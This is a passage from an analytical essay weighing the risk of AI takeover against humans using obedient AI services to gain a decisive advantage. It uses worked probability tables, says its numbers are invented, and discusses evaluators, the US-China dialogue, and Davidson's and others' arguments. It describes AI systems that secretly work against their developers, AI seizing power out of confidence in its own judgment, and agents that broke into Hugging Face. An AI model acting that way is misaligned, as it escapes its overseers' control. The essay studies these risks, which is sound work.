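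The agreements OpenAI announced with METR and three other organisations on 16 November are temporary and narrower. A team of six from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently, but Apollo can report any refusal to confirm. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but argued that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety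 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, who could also miss the most important danger here. Apollo is looking for models that secretly work against their developers, and that search would not detect an executive who used a perfectly obedient model to gain power.

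The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers more companies but is less demanding. Each company voluntarily agrees to internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. Most of these commitments had yet to be carried out when officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

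Neither step gives China or the United States a reason to fear the other less. Reducing that fear is closer to the purpose of the dialogue on "super intelligence" that the two governments agreed to in September, along with a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). When Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November, the details of the warning channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump said that day that he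 opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. It is not clear whether the dialogue had held a formal session by early December.

After the summit, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, as a wish to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. A warning channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The promise about human involvement is much harder to verify, because a single software setting may determine whether a drone waits for an officer's approval before firing.

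## Is the total risk smaller, or has it moved to the humans in control?

Drexler's model gives some reason to expect that an AI system is less likely to dominate the world than the classic argument suggests. But the same AI services would give people new ways to dominate it. Governments that promise to keep humans in charge of military AI assume that humans are the safer party. We need to count both risks to know whether the total is smaller or the danger now comes from people instead.

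### Adding up the risk

The risk from a decisive strategic advantage is a sum over the two kinds of holder:

risk = (chance that an AI gains the advantage × chance that this ends in permanent catastrophe) + (chance that humans gain it × chance that this ends in permanent catastrophe)

Each possible future counts once, under whoever holds the advantage in the end. If a president takes over the world and then loses control to a planning system, that future counts under AI.

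The numbers in the table are invented. The classic argument describes the unified-agent world. In the services world, most AI consists of bounded services under human direction.

| World | Holder | Chance of gaining the advantage | Chance of catastrophe if so | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unified agent | AI | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Unified agent | Humans | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Services | AI | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |
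| Services | Humans | x | 40% | 0.4x |

The total risk in the unified-agent world is 10%. The services world is safer if 2.4% + 0.4x is below 10%, that is, if x is below 19%.

In this example, moving to services makes AI dominance 7 points less likely. If all 7 points passed to people, their chance of dominance would rise from 5 to 12 per cent, and the total risk would be 7.2 per cent. The danger would have moved to people but also become smaller, because the example assumes that people do less harm with the advantage than an AI would. The total rises above 10 per cent only if services also create many new opportunities for human dominance.

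How many is too many depends on how dangerous the two holders are relative to each other:

highest safe x = 5% + 7% × (chance of catastrophe under AI / chance of catastrophe under humans)

| Catastrophe if an AI holds the advantage | Catastrophe if humans hold it | Services are safer if the human chance is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 40% | 19% |
| 80% | 80% | 12% |
| 40% | 80% | 8.5% |

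In the last row, human holders are the more dangerous ones, and a simple transfer of the 7 points would make the world worse.

No data exist to measure these chances. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, warns that data on such risks are scarce and that threats with so many sides are hard to capture in numbers. The sum helps show which disagreements matter, and the ratio between the two kinds of holder matters a great deal.

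The ratio also depends on what counts as a permanent catastrophe. Kasirzadeh includes both human extinction and a decline from which humanity's potential to thrive never recovers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the permanent loss of human influence, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. People keep that influence if they can still challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. By that standard, a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow could be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

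Someone who counts only extinction will see much less danger in human rule than in AI rule, since most dictators want subjects. If an AI with the advantage had a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction and a human with it had a 5 per cent chance, the services world would be safer even if people had nearly a 75 per cent chance of gaining the advantage. Many disagreements about whether human control is safer may be about whether a permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction.

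### Why human holders might hold back

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to form a singleton. Wu quotes four of them, which mean roughly the following:

- Bounded utility functions. What people want has a ceiling. A prime minister with a safe and rich country may gain little from owning the rest of the world.
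- Non-maximising decision rules. People follow rules, such as keeping treaties, even when breaking them would pay, and they often stop at "good enough".
- Confusion and uncertainty. Leaders may not realise that they have the advantage, or may doubt that an attempt to use it would work.
- Coordination problems. The cabinet, the army and the public may not agree to try.

Bostrom was thinking of organisations made of people. AI services would weaken the last two of these reasons, since a cabinet could use good intelligence analysis to learn how large its lead was, and replacing a ministry's staff with software would remove the people who might argue about the plan. The other two concern what leaders want and which rules they respect, and better services would not change either. But the leaders who work hardest to gain a decisive advantage are probably not easily satisfied.

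A second argument is that even bad human rulers share many values with everyone else. Seth Herd made it in a comment on YonatanK's *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (2025), a LessWrong post about the danger that a small group with obedient AI would kill most other people. Herd thought such a group would probably rebuild civilisation to its own vision. He expected the result to preserve a lot of human values and to contain more joy than suffering, unless the ruler's sadism permanently outweighed their empathy. He still called it "a real catastrophe", because humanity would probably lose much of its future potential.

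Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, doubted that the killing would happen. He thought the leaders of a great power with an overwhelming advantage would be more likely to disarm their rivals, perhaps by permanently taking away every other country's high technology. In his view, people elsewhere might be reduced to living as peasants but would survive.

Porter also expected any period of human dominance to be short, because the rulers' AI would soon be doing most of the thinking. This could matter more than how kind the rulers were. If people had a 16 per cent chance of gaining the advantage in the services world and AI had a 3 per cent chance, the total risk would be 8.8 per cent. But if people then lost control to their AI in a quarter of the cases where they gained the advantage, their share would fall to 12 per cent and the AI's would rise to 7. The total risk would then be 10.4 per cent,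 slightly more than in the unified-agent world.

A third reason for hope is that human tyrants die and their successors sometimes loosen the regime, while an AI system could pursue the same goal forever. But a ruler's death does not guarantee reform, as three generations of Kim family rule in North Korea show. A commenter called avturchin adds that AI powerful enough to give someone control of the world might also cure ageing, making anyone who survived its arrival practically immortal. Even without a cure, a ruler could leave behind AI services that continued to enforce the ruler's instructions.

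The last argument is that rulers depend on other people. *Populectomy.ai*, a longer essay by YonatanK on the same theme, treats this dependence as the foundation of civilisation. Killing large numbers of people has always required many willing helpers, who do not want to be killed themselves, so cooperating has usually been better than eliminating one's rivals. The essay argues that this reason for cooperating disappears once machines can do the killing.

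*The benevolence of the butcher* makes a similar point about money. Its title alludes to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest. In a market, people mostly get rich by providing things that others want. If 10,000 people owned all the robots and the AI that ran them, they could prosper even if no one else did.

Dependence is therefore the restraint that AI services remove most directly. Abundance might partly replace it, because owners who no longer need other people also gain less by robbing them. If the economy became a thousand times larger, keeping everyone at today's average standard of living would take about 0.1 per cent of it. A ruler would still need some kindness to pay for that, though very little. A ruler who feared a revolt might also see the population as a threat, no matter how little it cost to support.

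### Would an AI ruler be better than a human one?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he describes as rough, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He first argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and that people still benefit from both during their lives. Developers try to reward only good behaviour in AI systems, and they can monitor a system in training far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He found the AI models of the time more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

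But the comparison should be between an AI that has chosen to seize power and a person who has done the same, rather than between a random AI and a random person. Both are likely to be worse than average. Davidson notes that this could reverse the result, because we know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what people value.

For example, suppose we score values on a scale where the average person is at 0 and higher is better. Human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. AI scores have a higher average, 1, but also a larger standard deviation, 2. Suppose also that any person or AI system scoring below −1 will seize power if they can.

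| | Humans | AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of all | 0 | 1 |
| Share scoring below −1 | 16% | 16% |
| Average score of those below −1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |

The AI systems and the people are equally likely to seize power. The AI systems are better on average, but those that seize power are worse than the people who do.

Davidson then argues that a cut-off like this is misleading. Whether someone seizes power depends mainly on their respect for the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on their long-term goals. An AI could be kind and still take over because it was sure this would do more good. In the extreme case, if willingness to seize power were unrelated to a system's other values, AI systems that took over would still average 1. He thinks the two are more closely linked in people, because those who would seize power for themselves are more likely to be narcissistic,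 manipulative or callous. They may also enjoy cruelty or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely in an AI.

He also gives a lot of weight to competence, since a ruler of the whole world could make enormous mistakes and a very intelligent AI would avoid many of them. This matters little here because human directors would have AI planning services to advise them, and, as Davidson says, a person who followed such advice could do equally well.

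Davidson recognises that the weakest part of his case is the step from today's AI systems to future ones. Developers increasingly train AI on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing software. This rewards whatever gets the task done, and he worries that a system trained mostly this way might waste much of the future on things with no value to people. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not behave like the patient and honest models he describes, though we cannot infer from one incident how such systems would rule.

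A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people who had considered the question earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also pointed out that many readers had taken "might be worse" to mean "will be worse".

The risk from a collection of AI services depends on which people gain the advantage. Davidson has in mind a person who decides to take over the world, who would have to be unusually ruthless. A cabinet that pulled ahead because it feared its rivals would not have been selected for ruthlessness in the same way. In the worked case, the 40 per cent figure might be an average of lawful governments at 20 per cent and coup leaders at 80 per cent, with governments holding the advantage in two cases out of three. If coups accounted for half of the cases, the figure would be 50 per cent,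 and the highest safe chance of human dominance would fall from 19 to about 16 per cent. Preventing coups at home would therefore reduce the risk to the whole world even if it did not slow the leading country.

### The average person's point of view

In the LessWrong essay *To the average human, controlled AI is just as lethal as "misaligned" AI*, YonatanK compares the two dangers by what would happen to an ordinary person, whereas most comparisons consider humanity as a whole. He likens misaligned AI to the fear that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. The test succeeded without doing so, but a few weeks later bombs that worked as intended fell on two cities. He suggests that the test's success was no comfort to the people who lived there.

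His scenario does not require a superintelligent system. A group with automated weapons kills its human rivals, stops once the population is small enough, and then halts AI development because continuing would be an unnecessary risk. He thinks this danger adds to that of misaligned AI, which he does not claim is minor, and that people who accept the risk of misalignment for the sake of shared benefits may never receive them.

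The essay is right that the two risks add up and that its readers would not be among the few survivors. But YonatanK's further claim that the technology is "guaranteed to be lethal" for the average person does not follow. That would be true only if every group with the means to kill most people wanted to do it, and Porter's reply gives good reasons to think that most leaders would settle for less. The means could also remain divided among rivals who prevented one another from using them.

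Human dominance could also become possible sooner, since people can supply the planning that AI systems lack. Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage in each of ten years, while an AI has no chance in the first five years and a 2 per cent chance in each of the last five. Considered separately, each risk comes to just under 10 per cent over the ten years, because the AI's later start roughly offsets its higher yearly chance.

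A human takeover can also reduce the risk of AI takeover if it happens first. Rulers who halted AI development to protect their position would remove the chance that an AI later took power from them.

### Obedient AI and the alignment trade-off

The risks of AI takeover and human misuse are connected because measures that reduce one can increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this connection for AI that surpasses people in nearly all cognitive abilities. They call a system aligned if its goals match those of some group, the "alignment target". A system aligned with its owners will not try to overpower them, but it will help them overpower everybody else. A misaligned system is much harder to misuse because nobody can rely on it to carry out a long plan.

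They deny that this is a strict dilemma. No group could use a system against the others if it were aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally. A misaligned system with goals limited in time and scope might still have little reason to seize power. How long the alignment lasts also matters. If a system shares its owners' goals today but won't follow when those goals change, they can't depend on it for a plan that takes years. A system that does follow is more useful to its owners and more dangerous to everyone else.

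Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss training on human ratings, a current technique that developers use to make language models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to someone with bad aims. Harmlessness is meant to prevent such misuse, but users regularly find ways around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Developers don't need a workaround, since they can train the model however they like. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they don't estimate by how much.

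A collection of services has almost the same trade-off. The limits that keep a service from seeking power for itself don't stop its directors from using it to seek power. A service that reliably does only what its client asks is the safest kind from the client's point of view. In the worked case, the same cause may have lowered an AI's chance of gaining the advantage from 10 to 3 per cent and raised people's chance, so a government can't assume that it will reduce the first risk without increasing the second.

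Some safeguards reduce both the risk from misaligned AI and the risk from the humans who control it. Requiring several independent officials to approve a large military operation would obstruct a misaligned planning system as well as an ambitious general. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise recommend good governance, methods for controlling AI that may be misaligned, and making systems harder to trick.

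### Does blaming people show that AI is safe?

Some critics accept that people could do terrible things with AI and conclude that we should worry about the people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this view from newspaper articles and interviews, and call it the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limits such as ignorance, bias, selfishness and recklessness, in the people who design AI as well as those who use or regulate it. The reconstructed argument runs as follows:

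1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. We can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. We already have other good reasons to do that.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that AI poses no existential risk, because its conclusion is about how to spend money. Blaming the user explains how an existential disaster would happen but doesn't make it less likely. Nearly every road accident involves a human mistake, but that doesn't make cars harmless or brakes a waste of money. Swoboda and colleagues count misuse as one of the two main ways AI could cause human extinction.

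Swoboda and colleagues doubt that every case involves frailty. Several research groups, each working carefully, might publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could say that combining them without enough thought is also frailty, but if every bad outcome of a technology counts as human frailty, the first premise becomes true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Making it informative requires specifying which mistakes would lead to disaster, and finding that out requires studying the AI takeover scenarios that the argument was meant to set aside.

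They add that people may not be able to overcome their limits well enough. Experts as prominent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about AI risk that at least one side must be badly wrong. If superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity probably has only one chance to respond correctly, so it could not learn from a disaster and then correct its weaknesses.

In the worked case, completely solving human misuse would still leave the services world with a 2.4 per cent risk from AI holders. But the argument is right on an important point, which Swoboda and colleagues accept: people could reduce many serious AI risks by dealing with familiar human failings. If most of the danger in a services world comes from human holders, then laws, elections and independent courts are a larger part of AI safety than the classic argument suggests.

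### Would several holders be safer than one?

If no single holder is trustworthy, dividing the power among several might help. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "polarity problem" for the question of whether one powerful AI system or many will shape the future. They tentatively conclude that many systems would be safer for humanity.

Their thought experiment assumes that each new superintelligent system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about 10 per cent will be on humanity's side, and people could also join coalitions with some of the rest, as small countries do. Wu adds that an unfriendly AI might protect people because exterminating them would help its rivals.

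The main danger in a world of many powers is lasting conflict, in which people could die as bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such conflict were likely enough, humanity might do better to gamble once on a single ruler.

Their argument is about AI holders, and it is weaker for human ones. In their example, a single AI ruler turns out badly nine times out of ten, so several powers are the better choice even if the chance of a ruinous war is very high. In the worked case, a single human ruler leads to catastrophe four times out of ten, so several human powers would be safer only if their combined chance of ruining the world was below 40 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of ruinous war each year adds up to about 40 per cent over fifty years. Dividing power among states is therefore safer only if those states can make war between them very unlikely, or if the period of danger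 is short.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask which outcome to expect. In their simplest model, the first system tries to disable the second before the second has built a defence, and it succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second system is behind the first. If an attack takes six months to prepare, a defence takes three and the lag is four, the leader wins, because six is less than seven. If the lag is only two months, the defence is ready in time. The second system has to make up its lag as well as build its defence, so the leader wins even when attack and defence are equally quick.

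They argue provisionally that attacks will often be quicker to prepare than defences, partly because of how cyberattacks work. If a network has 20 equally hidden flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, there is only a 5 per cent chance that they have found the same one, so the attack succeeds 95 per cent of the time. But large investments can favour the defender. If the defender finds and repairs 19 of the 20 flaws, an attacker who finds one flaw succeeds only 5 per cent of the time.

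The model fits new AI systems better than it fits states. In the model, the second actor starts with no defence, whereas a nuclear power already has a deterrent when the race begins. Countries without a deterrent are in the same position as the model's second actor.

### Harm without any decisive advantage

The sum so far leaves out disasters in which nobody gains a decisive advantage, some of which a small group could cause. Swoboda and colleagues describe how AI could help people design deadlier pathogens and give far more people access to expert knowledge, while the cost of making DNA falls. More potential actors do not necessarily make a decisive advantage more likely, because they also obstruct one another. But a group that wants to release a virus doesn't need an advantage over anyone. If 100 groups each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, the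 chance that at least one would cause it would be 9.5 per cent.

Other disasters might have no single culprit. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" existential risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken the systems societies rely on, until a shock they would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She contrasts this with the usual "decisive" picture, in which one sudden event ends or permanently damages civilisation. She compares the accumulation of harms to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor. Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it could leave a society running smoothly without human influence, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in breakdown.

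Her example is set in 2040. AI assistants spread personalised propaganda until rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Surveillance destroys trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a government that people don't trust will struggle to convince them that a warning about the power supply is real.

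Kasirzadeh's thought experiment shows that such a path is conceivable, but not that it is likely. The last step, to permanent harm, is the hardest to defend, because societies have recovered from wars, plagues and economic collapses, and her own diagram allows for partial recoveries. For the harm to be permanent, something would have to prevent people from rebuilding. She argues that dense connections between economies, governments and armies could let failures spread faster than anyone could repair them.

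Harm without a decisive advantage could be larger in a services world, because more people would have powerful AI and services that use one another's results can pass on mistakes. In the worked case, such harm might add 1 percentage point to the risk in the unified-agent world and 4 in the services world. The services world would then be safer only if people's chance of gaining the advantage stayed below 11.5 per cent, instead of 19. If all 7 points of AI-held advantage passed to people, their chance would rise to 12 per cent and the total risk would be 11.2 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the unified-agent world.
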